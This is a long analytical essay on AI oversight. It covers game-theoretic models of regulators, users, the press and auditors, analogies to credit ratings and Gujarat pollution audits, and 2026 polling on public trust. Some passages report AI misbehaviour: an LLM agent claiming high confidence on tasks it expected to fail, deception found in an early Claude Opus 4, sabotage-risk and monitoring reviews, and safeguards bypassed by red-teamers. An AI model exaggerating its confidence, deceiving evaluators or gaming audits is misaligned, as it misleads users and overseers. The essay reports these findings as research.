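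If enforcement instead costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing even when everybody trusts it, because its funding is only 4. The growth rate of regulators who give up is now +1, so the good state is no longer stable. In simulations with 100 members in each group, Alalawi and colleagues find that trust and safety then never emerge if unsafe AI is harmful. If unsafe AI is mildly useful, conditional trust reduces the use of AI, because discerning users turn down products that blind users would have adopted. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier models, since an evaluator needs expensive hardware and must compete with developers for skilled staff.

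In the model, users can choose only between conditional trust and no trust. If some users instead trusted blindly, an idle regulator would keep the funding from those users and lose the rest. A regulator would therefore gain from enforcing only if the share of users who would leave an idle regulator is greater than the cost of enforcement divided by total funding.

| Cost of enforcement | Share of users who must be ready to leave |
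|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | Not even 100% is enough |

If enforcement is cheap, a small minority of discerning users can make the regulator do its job. Most of the public could then trust it blindly without doing any damage, which is a point in favour of light scrutiny by ordinary citizens.

The discerning minority is hard to maintain. While every regulator enforces, blind and discerning users both get a payoff of 4. If finding out how the regulator is doing lowers a discerning user's payoff by even 0.1, blind users do better, and others copy them. The discerning share shrinks until it falls below 12.5%, and then regulators stop enforcing. In this extended version, conditional trust lasts only if checking on the regulator barely lowers users' payoffs.

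Several of the preprint's recommendations would reduce that cost. Alalawi and colleagues want governments to register models, so that people can match an evaluation to the product it covers. They also suggest that evaluators announce their experiments in advance and later explain how they dealt with anything unexpected. Comparing the plan with the results gives readers some evidence of how thoroughly the evaluator looked for problems, which a verdict of "safe" alone does not provide.

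### When trust means checking less

Alalawi and colleagues treat using a product as trusting it, while Bashir and colleagues measure trust by how seldom users check. Bashir and colleagues' full model includes users who never adopt the product, users who adopt it and never check, users who always check, users who check less after a run of good results, and users who give up on the product after a run of bad results. Users who check stop using the product if they find it unsafe.

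The model has three simple long-run outcomes:

- Users stay away and developers make unsafe products. This is stable if unsafe products harm their users.
- Users adopt unsafe products. This is stable if the products still benefit them and the penalty for being unsafe is lower than the cost of complying.
- Users adopt safe products. This is stable if the penalty is higher than the cost of complying.

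In the safe outcome, developers behave well even though every user has stopped checking, which seems to be what a defender of light scrutiny wants. However, the model assumes a regulator that never misses an unsafe product, because it penalises the developer every time somebody adopts one, without anyone having to find the fault first. By the same reasoning as in the inspection game, if the penalty were 1 and complying cost 0.5, a real regulator would have to catch more than half of all unsafe products to deter developers from making them.

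Bashir and colleagues give a second condition for safety, that users are able to check at least occasionally. Their stability analysis does not require this, but their simulations show why it matters when penalties are weak. In many of these, complying costs the developer 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. Each user brings in 4 a round for up to ten rounds. A developer earns 3.5 a round from each user if it complies. If it cuts corners, it earns 3.9 from users who never check but averages only 0.39 from those who do, because they leave after the first round. Complying is therefore more profitable when more than about 11% of users check, so here too a small minority can protect everyone.

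Whether the minority survives depends on how much checking reduces a user's payoff. In these simulations, an unsafe product reduces it by 0.8 a round. A user who always checks avoids nine-tenths of that loss but takes the loss from checking every round, so checking is worse than being cheated if it reduces the payoff by more than 0.72. When the reduction is small, all developers soon comply. When it is 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles, because users check less when products are safe and developers then take advantage. When it is 1, most users stop checking, developers start cutting corners, and users eventually abandon the product.

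Safety can survive higher checking costs if people experiment more. In another set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error from their own results instead of copying others. Enough users kept checking occasionally to deter developers from breaking the rules when a check cost 1, but not when it cost 2. When users and developers made random choices more often, 56% of developers still complied at a cost of 2. When they learned faster, users gave up occasional checks sooner, and safety collapsed at a cost of 1.5.

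So both models support making checks easier, for example by publishing audits and test reports in a standard form. Their support is not quite independent, because The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote both papers, as well as the studies of journalists and language models that follow, and the papers share many assumptions.

### Journalists as inspectors

Ordinary users can hardly test a frontier model, but they can read what others have found. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) leave out the regulator and have the press do the checking instead. They mention a 2024 Vox investigation that revealed that OpenAI's contracts prevented departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story came out.

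Users in the model can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates developers and is right with probability q, but following it costs money. The other is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. A developer that gets a bad write-up loses the outlet's readers as users.

Suppose each user is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 0.5 per user, and everyone follows the good outlet, which is right with probability q. A safe developer earns 4q − 0.5, and an unsafe one earns 4(1 − q) from readers whom the outlet has misinformed. Safety is therefore more profitable if the outlet is right more than 56% of the time. If safety cost 2, the outlet would have to be right more than 75% of the time. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also find that the press has to be more accurate when investigations are more expensive, because otherwise readers go back to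 the free outlet. If the press is inaccurate enough, or if safety or investigations are expensive enough, all developers make unsafe products.

A good news outlet can lose its followers for the same reason a good regulator can. Suppose that all developers are safe, a safe product is worth 4, and the outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.2 to follow. Its readers get 3.4 on average, because they pay to follow it and it sometimes warns them off a safe product, while people who adopt everything get 4. So readers stop following the outlet, and developers can then profit by cutting corners.

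Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, return the regulator to the model and treat commentators as a fourth group that may or may not do its job. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. They can pay to investigate, or save the money and guess. They investigate developers in one version of the model and regulators in the other.

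When commentators investigate developers, the model does have a stable state, where nobody gains by changing strategy, in which users adopt AI, developers make it safe and regulators do nothing. Suppose a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong, half of all guesses are right, and investigating uses up 0.5. A commentator who investigates then earns 0.5 on average, and one who guesses earns 0. A developer earns 3.5 if it complies and nothing if a commentator exposes it as unsafe, so it complies. A regulator that enforced would waste 0.5, so it does nothing.

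Of all the results from these models, this comes closest to supporting light scrutiny by governments. But someone still scrutinises every developer, and users act on the findings. If an investigation cost 5, commentators would investigate only if being right were worth more than 9. The state is also stable partly because Balabanova and colleagues do not let users adopt AI without listening to commentators. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do allow this, and it drives readers away in their model.

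When commentators investigate regulators instead, regulators have to do their jobs. With an investigation cost of 0.5 and the same payoffs as before, it is stable for all four groups to do their jobs. A free press can therefore remove the need for enforcement or force regulators to enforce, depending on whom it investigates.

The press probably cannot watch developers closely enough to replace a regulator of frontier AI. In 2024 anyone could see that Google's search engine had recommended putting glue on pizza, and the story spread at once. A reporter would find it much harder to establish whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power company, since the developer controls access to the model and a government may classify the results. Reporters can more realistically check whether a regulator has published its test reports. The Associated Press needed no access to any model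 to report that the US testing centre had stopped publishing some of its reports.

### Language models as players

Evolutionary models assume that people copy strategies that succeed. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models make the choices instead. They told three copies of the same model to play a user, a developer and a regulator, gave them the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues, and had them choose without communicating. They used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024, in games of one round and ten rounds.

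In the one-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o players mostly declined to trust under the ordinary rules, but became more trusting and more compliant under conditional trust. Mistral players often trusted, complied and enforced under the ordinary rules, but mostly did none of these under conditional trust, even when enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly and the theory predicted the opposite.

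The ten-round games were no more consistent. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. Mistral's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. In one-round games with conditional trust, Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, making the user cautious, for example, or the regulator strict. Most of these games ended without trust or safety, whichever model was playing.

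They hypothesize that the players' pessimism may reflect distrust of regulators in the models' training text. If changing the model can reverse the main result, the experiment is weak evidence about how people would behave. It may be more relevant to governments considering letting AI agents help design regulation.

Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test that added commentators as a fourth player. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when the reward for being right was high enough, and regulators did nothing when commentators were investigating developers. Contrary to the theory, regulators also mostly did nothing when commentators were investigating them.

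The wording of the prompt may partly explain this result. It describes lenient regulation before strict regulation, fast development before careful development, and rejecting AI before adopting it. The players then chose between "Option A" and "Option B", but in the payoffs Option A meant regulating strictly, developing carefully and adopting AI. If a player matched the options to the descriptions in order, its choice would have counted as the opposite action in three of the four roles.

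### Harm that users do not feel

The most serious omission in these models is harm to people who never use the product. In the models, anyone who doesn't use it gets a payoff of 0, however dangerous it is. But if an AI model helps someone attack a power company, people who never used it may lose electricity.

Suppose an unsafe product is worth 0.8 to its user and does harm worth 2 to other people, so each use leaves society worse off by 1.2. In the basic model of Alalawi and colleagues, all users would still adopt it, and the state of full trust without safety would be as stable as before.

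Harm to others also undermines conditional trust. Discerning users discipline a regulator by refusing products when it fails to enforce. Refusing is in their own interest when unsafe products harm the people who use them, but when the harm falls on strangers, each refusal lowers the user's payoff by 0.8, and users who ignore the regulator's failure do better. The problem does not arise in Alalawi and colleagues' model because its conditional users cannot change their minds and adopt the product anyway. For the frontier hazards that worry governments most, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, users therefore have little selfish reason to be the discerning public that the model depends on.

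In the models, society also recovers from any harm. In the cycle where a third of developers cut corners on average, each bad period ends when regulators return to work, and no one is left worse off. If each cycle carried a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster in twenty cycles would be 64%. An average level of safety that is acceptable for a product with small, frequent faults could be far too low for one whose faults are rare but permanent.

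The link between trust and the regulator's income is doubtful too. Conditional trust works in the model because a regulator loses its funding when users leave. The European Commission's AI Office is funded from the EU budget whether or not people use chatbots. If users abandoned AI because they distrusted the Office, legislators might cut its budget to punish it or increase it to fix the problem. A regulator whose income did depend on the use of AI would have a reason to enforce the rules, but also to assure the public that AI was safe.

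Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. Users cannot choose between competing AI systems, and developers cannot move to a country with weaker rules. The model also does not fully capture the race between developers, which would probably raise the cost of complying well above 0.5. If that cost exceeded the penalty of 1.5, developers would cut corners even if every regulator enforced the rules and every user was attentive.

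Finally, conditional users in the model always know which regulators enforce. If they noticed only some failures, the effect would be the same as if only some users were discerning. They would need to notice one failure in eight with enforcement at 0.5, and seven in eight with enforcement at 3.5. A regulator that does nothing could also publish reassuring reports, and users who could not tell these from real ones would reward the regulator for publishing them.

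## When an audit or a safety claim is believed whatever it is worth

Auditors and developers, like idle regulators, can publish reassuring reports with little work behind them. The damage these reports do depends on how well readers can judge their worth.

A signal is anything people can observe and use to infer something they cannot see. It is informative if it is more likely to appear when the hidden fact is true than when it is false. A smoke alarm is informative even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. An alarm that rings every hour, whether or not there is a fire, is uninformative.

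### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 80% of AI models are safe and that auditors pass 95% of the safe ones. A strict auditor also passes 10% of unsafe models, while a lax one passes 90%. If each audited the same 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 20 | 180 |
| Chance that a model with a pass is safe | 97% | 81% |
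| Chance that a model without a pass is safe | 18% | 67% |

Without any audit, a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and a pass from the lax auditor raises that to about 81%. But someone who assumes that all auditors are strict will be 97% sure that any model with a pass is safe. If the auditor was lax, it has passed nine times as many unsafe models as she supposes.

If she learned that half of all auditors were lax, but not which ones, she should be about 88% sure. She would then trust the strict auditor's passes too little. A strict audit costs more to do, but developers would have no reason to pay more for it.

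The public cannot tell a lax auditor from a strict one by pass rates alone. The lax auditor passes 94% of models and the strict one 78%, but a strict auditor would also pass 94% if 99% of models were safe. The public does not know how many models are safe, which is why it needs auditors.

Even strict, honest auditors can mislead people if developers publish only the passes. Suppose each developer can go to five strict auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and announce a pass if any of them gives one. Nearly all the safe models would then get a pass, but so would 41% of the unsafe ones. The chance that a model with an announced pass is safe would fall from 97% to 91%.

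A developer can also skip the auditor and say that its model is safe. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, is not bound by it, and cannot be checked on it. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where she is going. But a developer with an unsafe model usually gains as much from being believed as one with a safe model. If both make the same statement, listeners should keep their estimate at 80%.

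### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into layers, so that losses hit the lowest first. The banks chose and paid the rating agencies, such as Moody's, that graded the layers. In a typical pool of risky mortgages, 80% to 95% of the value received the highest grade, triple-A.

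The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, examined Moody's in detail. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities, according to the commission staff's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In the same period it gave a triple-A rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, a grade that only six private-sector companies in the United States held in early 2010. In 2006 it issued 30 of these ratings every working day, and 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities were later downgraded.

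The business was profitable. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex securities like these, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

One explanation is that buyers believed the ratings. The commission concluded that investors relied on the agencies "often blindly". According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, James Cayne, who had run the investment bank Bear Stearns, said that the rating was the basis for buying and that nobody there could judge whether one bank's AA security was better than another's. These were professionals with a lot of money at stake, so it would be surprising if ordinary voters could do better with a technical report on an AI model.

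But people may still pay for a certificate that nobody believes. Regulators had written credit ratings into their rules, and some investors could hold only highly rated securities. Suppose a bank must use shareholders' money for $8 of every $100 it puts into ordinary bonds, but for only $1.60 of every $100 it puts into triple-A bonds, which is close to what American banks faced. If shareholders' money costs ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the triple-A rating saves the bank 64 cents a year on each $100 of bonds, however bad the bonds are.

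Suppose an agency can rate 100 bonds, 60 of which are sound, and must spend 0.2 per bond to find out which ones. Buyers will pay an extra 0.5 for a bond they know to be sound, plus the 0.64 that a triple-A rating saves them. The agency can charge issuers everything a rating adds to the price. If it investigates all 100 bonds and rates only the sound ones, it makes 60 × 1.14 − 20, or 48.4. If it gives all 100 a triple-A without investigating, buyers no longer pay the 0.5 but still pay the 0.64, so the agency makes 64.

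Without the rule, the agency would earn 10 by investigating and nothing by rating everything. Once the rule makes a triple-A worth more than 0.25, the agency switches to rating everything. Its ratings then become uninformative, even though nobody in the example is fooled.

Opp, Opp and Harris develop this argument more fully in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. They show that rules favouring highly rated securities always increase the number of such securities, but can make ratings either more or less informative. If the rules favour these securities strongly enough, the agency stops investigating and inflates its ratings.

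The two explanations call for different remedies. Publishing the certifier's record should help if buyers trust a certificate too much, but buyers who want it for its legal benefits may already know the record and buy anyway.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the agencies' failures were honest mistakes, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country at once. Many of the downgraded securities also went on to repay most of what they owed. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that also point to a conflict of interest. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. In the other, the ratings of an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had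 more business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues then tested the conflict of interest directly in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required the state's most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

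These safeguards achieved little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely read them, and the auditors and factories agreed that they were unreliable. Factories kept buying them because the law required it, much as banks kept buying triple-A securities because of the capital rules.

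The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them unannounced |
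| What accuracy earned | Nothing | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

To see how false the ordinary reports were, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, but only 19% were actually in that range.

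Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new ones. So the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at factories under the old rules were within the limits, but auditors reported about 84% as within them. If auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, a reading they passed had a 66% chance of being within the limit under the old rules and about a 92% chance under the new ones.

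Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most at the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. More honest reports might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had never acted on them.

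The researchers introduced the new rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depended on one another. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers, and without rechecks a factory could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' rechecks.

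The regulator had helped to plan the study, and the researchers later pressed for changes to the audit system, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Still, a factory chimney is easy to recheck. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get much the same reading, but agreement is less certain between two teams testing what an AI model can do.

### Who would audit the auditors of AI

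Frontier developers mostly choose their own outside testers. Several American proposals would give such arrangements a basis in law. The government would decide what counts as safe enough and license private "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers meet the standard.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far these proposals have got. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them. A California bill that would have offered protection from lawsuits failed this session.

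*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, argues for private verifiers. It says that companies understand the technology better than officials do, and that models change faster than rules can, but that verifiers could keep up. The government would still make the decisions that need public authority, such as how much risk to accept. Verifiers, rather than developers, would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or used outdated methods. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped to develop the idea, and Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that backed the Californian bill.

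They support private oversight but are critical of self-regulation, which they write can reduce political support for binding rules by creating an appearance of accountability without the substance. An uninformative certificate would do the same, so much depends on whether licensing makes the difference they expect.

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Licences would do little by themselves to solve this problem. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, but that threat had little effect until somebody rechecked their work.

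The legal benefits of verification could make matters worse. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed verifier, unless the other side proved otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman see such benefits as a way to create demand for verification. But a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would value the presumption whether or not the tests were any good, just as banks valued a triple-A rating. If Opp and colleagues are right, a large legal benefit would lead verifiers to issue many certificates and might give them a reason to stop checking.

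AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a hazard loses its own money, so it has a reason to look closely even though the developer pays it. In response to such proposals, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price the risk until the law establishes who is responsible for which harms. Moreover, an insurer that covers the first $1 billion of a $100 billion disaster has only a hundredth of the loss at stake, and it has few past disasters from which to calculate a premium.

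Gujarat's remedies could be adapted to AI. A public body could assign verifiers to developers at random and pay the verifiers from an industry levy. The rechecks would be harder than at a factory. Apollo Research also warned in 2023 that developers might overfit to audits, so that their models did well in the tests without being safer. A second team would not detect this by repeating the same tests.

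### Paying auditors who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), by some of the same researchers as the work on conditional trust, models how a government should pay auditors. In the model, an auditor can invest in good methods or do the job cheaply. Developers can tell which it has done but the government cannot, and many developers behave well only if their auditor is good.

Suppose that good methods cost an auditor 1 for each developer it audits and that the government has 3 to offer as a reward. Developers behave well under a good auditor and badly under a cheap one, who never catches them. If half of the cheap auditor's misses later come to light, the average results are:

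| What the government pays for | Good auditor gets | Cheap auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each violation the auditor catches | −1 | 0 |
| Every audit | 2 | 3 |
| Every audit, unless a miss comes to light | 2 | 1.5 |

Paying auditors for the violations they catch fails because a good auditor deters violations and then has none left to catch, a problem familiar from the inspection game. Paying for every audit rewards cheap auditors more than good ones. Only the third rule makes good methods worthwhile for auditors, and Bova et al. recommend it under the name "Vigilant Incentives". The bonuses in Gujarat worked similarly, because an auditor who truthfully reported a clean factory could earn as much as one who exposed a dirty one.

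The third rule works only if misses come to light. With a payment of 3, good methods pay off for an auditor only if more than a third of misses are discovered. If one in ten is discovered, the payment has to be above 10. The flaws that matter most in frontier models may stay hidden for years, so a government would have to look for misses itself, and Bova et al. accept that it would need a strong capacity of its own to monitor the market. Their scheme gives private auditors better reasons to work hard, but it still depends on government scrutiny.

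They mention two other drawbacks. When the hazard is low, good auditors slow companies down for little benefit, and a government may not know how high the hazard is until it is too late to change course. The incentives also work less well with about ten AI companies than with fifty, and there are fewer than ten frontier developers.

### Tests that a developer would rather not run

Auditors and regulators often start from a developer's own test results, and the developer decides which tests to run. Similarly, regulators have for years let many large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Researchers in Germany found that banks reported lower chances of default for loans under this system than for loans still under the older rules. But the loans rated with the banks' own models defaulted more often, and the banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests the banks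 knew these loans were riskier than reported.

In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) cite that study, among others, to support the common worry that banks keep their best models for themselves and show regulators flattering ones. They show that the obvious remedy, making banks hand over everything, can backfire.

In their example, a bank is considering a project that may be in any of four equally likely states. The project benefits society only in the best state. Its shareholders would also gain in one other state, because the bank's lenders would bear much of the loss. The bank can run a detailed test, which identifies the state, or a rough one, which shows only whether the project is in the worst state.

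If the regulator sees every test, the bank runs only the rough one. The regulator allows the project in three of the four states because it is worthwhile on average across those three. The bank goes ahead in all three, and society gains 0.05 on average. If the regulator lets the bank keep the detailed test private, the bank runs both tests and shows the regulator only the rough one. It then drops the project in the one of those three states where its shareholders would lose, and society gains 0.10.

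This is a real argument for lighter scrutiny, because if a developer must disclose everything it learns about a model's dangers, its lawyers may advise it to learn less. But the bank in the example avoids a bad project only because its own shareholders would lose money on it. If a model would harm only people outside the company, the developer may have no such motive to act on what a private test finds, and then the test protects nobody.

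The result also depends on how much the bank has borrowed. In a version with less debt, the bank runs the detailed test even though the regulator will see it, and society gains 0.15, the most possible. Leitner and Yilmaz also assume that the regulator can neither order a particular test nor run one. A regulator with access to the model, such as the EU's AI Office, depends less on what the developer chose to find out.

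### Why trust makes exaggeration safe

In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI agent tells its user how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself. She does not know how able or honest the agent is. The agent gains from earning the fee now and from keeping a good enough reputation to earn more fees later.

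In a model where an agent tells a user how confident it is of completing a task, consistently honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium. If the user fully trusted these reports, she would put any failure down to bad luck. The agent would then have a reason to claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, because it could collect the fee and keep its reputation.

Knowing that the agent exaggerates may not help the user. Suppose that a task is worth 10 to her, that doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 4, and that the agent's fee is 1. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent succeeds 90% of the time at three-quarters of tasks and 30% of the time at the rest. With honest reports, she delegates only the first kind and gains an average of 1.5 per task compared with doing everything herself. If the agent always claims high confidence,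 she can't tell the two kinds apart and has to rely on its average success rate of 75%. She is still right to delegate everything, but she gains only 0.5 per task, even if she knows that the agent exaggerates.

Arghal and colleagues also had a language model play the agent, and told the model its true chance of success on each task. When that chance was low, it still claimed high confidence 56% of the time. They calculate that its reporting would eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even a shrewd user could not recover.

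A developer vouching for its own model is similarly tempted to exaggerate, because a public that is sure of the developer's honesty may treat a failure as an unforeseeable accident. The comparison is imperfect, because the user in the theoretical model sees at once whether a delegated task has failed, while a dangerous weakness in a frontier model may not show for a long time, which makes exaggeration even safer for the developer.

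Exaggeration can sometimes help, though. *Political Economy of Transparency* (Galvão, 2018) describes governments that report on the state of the economy and want to seem competent. A less competent government sometimes says conditions are good when they are bad. Entrepreneurs who believe it invest more, and this can leave people better off because each business is more productive when enough others also invest.

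This is one of the few models in which a false official report partly makes itself true, but only while trust in the government's reports is low. Entrepreneurs then discount the good news and invest a little more than they otherwise would. When trust is high, they invest far too much and end up worse off, so even in this model high trust makes false reassurance harmful. Galvão mentions related research on emerging economies, where rises in a government's popularity predicted financial crises better than credit booms did.

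AI may have some benefits of this kind, because a tool becomes more useful as more people build on it. But if a model is dangerous, wider use also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

### What outsiders have found

Outside checks of developers' safety claims in 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. In May 2025 Anthropic published the findings of an outside test of an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. The testers had found so much deception that they advised against releasing that version. Anthropic released a later version after further training. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

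The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These results are much more informative than a pass or a fail, because they show both that the safeguards had improved and that they still did not hold.

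METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

These checks show that outsiders can find things that developers missed or judged differently. They are a poor guide to how reliable developers' claims are in general, because most took place with the developer's consent, and a developer with something to hide would presumably be slower to give it. Publishing an unwelcome result is better evidence of honesty than publishing a welcome one, because it goes against the developer's interests, but the public doesn't know how many results went unpublished.

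In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had adopted safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model that might help hackers, the developer might argue that the model fails certain tests, that the testers tried hard to make it succeed, and that a filter would block most of any help it could still give. A critic can attack each step separately, which is impossible with a bare statement that the model is safe. Doubt also adds up quickly across the steps. If all three must be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has an 86% chance.

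Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with uneven results. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway. The independent adviser responsible for checking their work approved it without checking it properly.

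## What the public believes about AI oversight in 2026

Reassuring reports and safety claims can keep scrutiny light only if people believe whoever makes them. In the United States, home to most frontier developers, most adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all.

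Most Americans also want developers to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% of people chose slowing down and another 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A week later, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported a poll by the news agency and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. An earlier YouGov poll put the share saying "too fast" at 71%, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

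The British seem to feel much the same about the companies. About three in five say they are not fans of the big AI companies, according to Hale's (2026) *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Their worry about the technology is growing too, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### Whom Americans trust

A person can trust a chatbot, the company that makes it, the government that regulates it and the experts who test it to quite different degrees, but polls usually cover one or two of these at a time. YouGov (2026) asked about AI itself in February 2026. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported a January poll that asked registered voters whether the federal government could regulate AI properly. The Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar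 question in 2025, and Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds* reports the results.

| Whom or what | Date | Trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | February 2026 | 35% | 58% |
| Leaders of AI companies | September 2026 | 24% | 74% |
| Federal government, to regulate AI properly | January 2026 | 36% | 63% |
| The United States, to regulate AI effectively | 2025 | 44% | 47% |

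The questions differ in wording, so the gap between 36% and 44% may mean little, but people clearly trust company leaders least. This is a problem for the argument for light scrutiny, because in the models where trust makes light regulation the best policy, people trust the businesses, and trust in officials does not help.

The questions about government also don't measure confidence in any particular oversight body. Probably few voters have heard of the testing centre inside the Commerce Department, so few can have an opinion about how well it tests models.

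People who use AI don't necessarily trust it. YouGov found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% did not trust it much or at all, so at least 21% had used it despite having little or no trust in it. Even the heaviest users in an early 2026 survey were more likely to expect AI's overall impact to be negative (34%) than positive (23%), according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*.

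Gallup found that American attitudes to AI and to businesses' use of it worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Federal scrutiny was light throughout, which counts against the idea that light scrutiny preserves trust. Light scrutiny may not have caused the decline, since people also worry about jobs, and a summer of security incidents probably contributed.

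### Experts, companies and machines

The polls provide the least evidence about public views of outside experts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question did not specify who would write the standards or check that companies met them. When voters in an undated Fox News poll had to choose an overseer, 28% picked the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So people may agree on independent checks and still distrust whoever does them.

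In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) explain why trust in science, experts, business and government should not be added together. They analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was believing that science and technology make the world better. People who were comfortable with experts making decisions also tended to be more favourable, as did those with more confidence in business. But after controlling for the other factors, more confidence in government was sometimes associated with a less favourable view.

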